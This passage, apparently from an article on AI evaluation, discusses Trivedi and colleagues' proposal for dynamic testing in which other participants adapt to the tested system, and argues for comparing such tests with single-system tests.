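Trivedi and colleagues therefore propose dynamic evaluation, in which the other participants adapt to the system being tested. As the table shows, the result depends heavily on which participants the tester chooses. The researchers want testers to state how the other participants learn, how far each tries to anticipate the rest, and which equilibrium the test is meant to find. They also want scores to be comparable between tests. They know of no existing method that meets all their requirements.

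Tests of single systems are still necessary, because a program that leaks customers' data will do so whether or not it has rivals. Researchers could find out how much tests of coupled systems add by running both kinds before a system's release and checking which better predicted its behaviour in use. If the single-system tests predicted prices, failures and losses just as well, developers would have little reason to pay for the more complicated ones.
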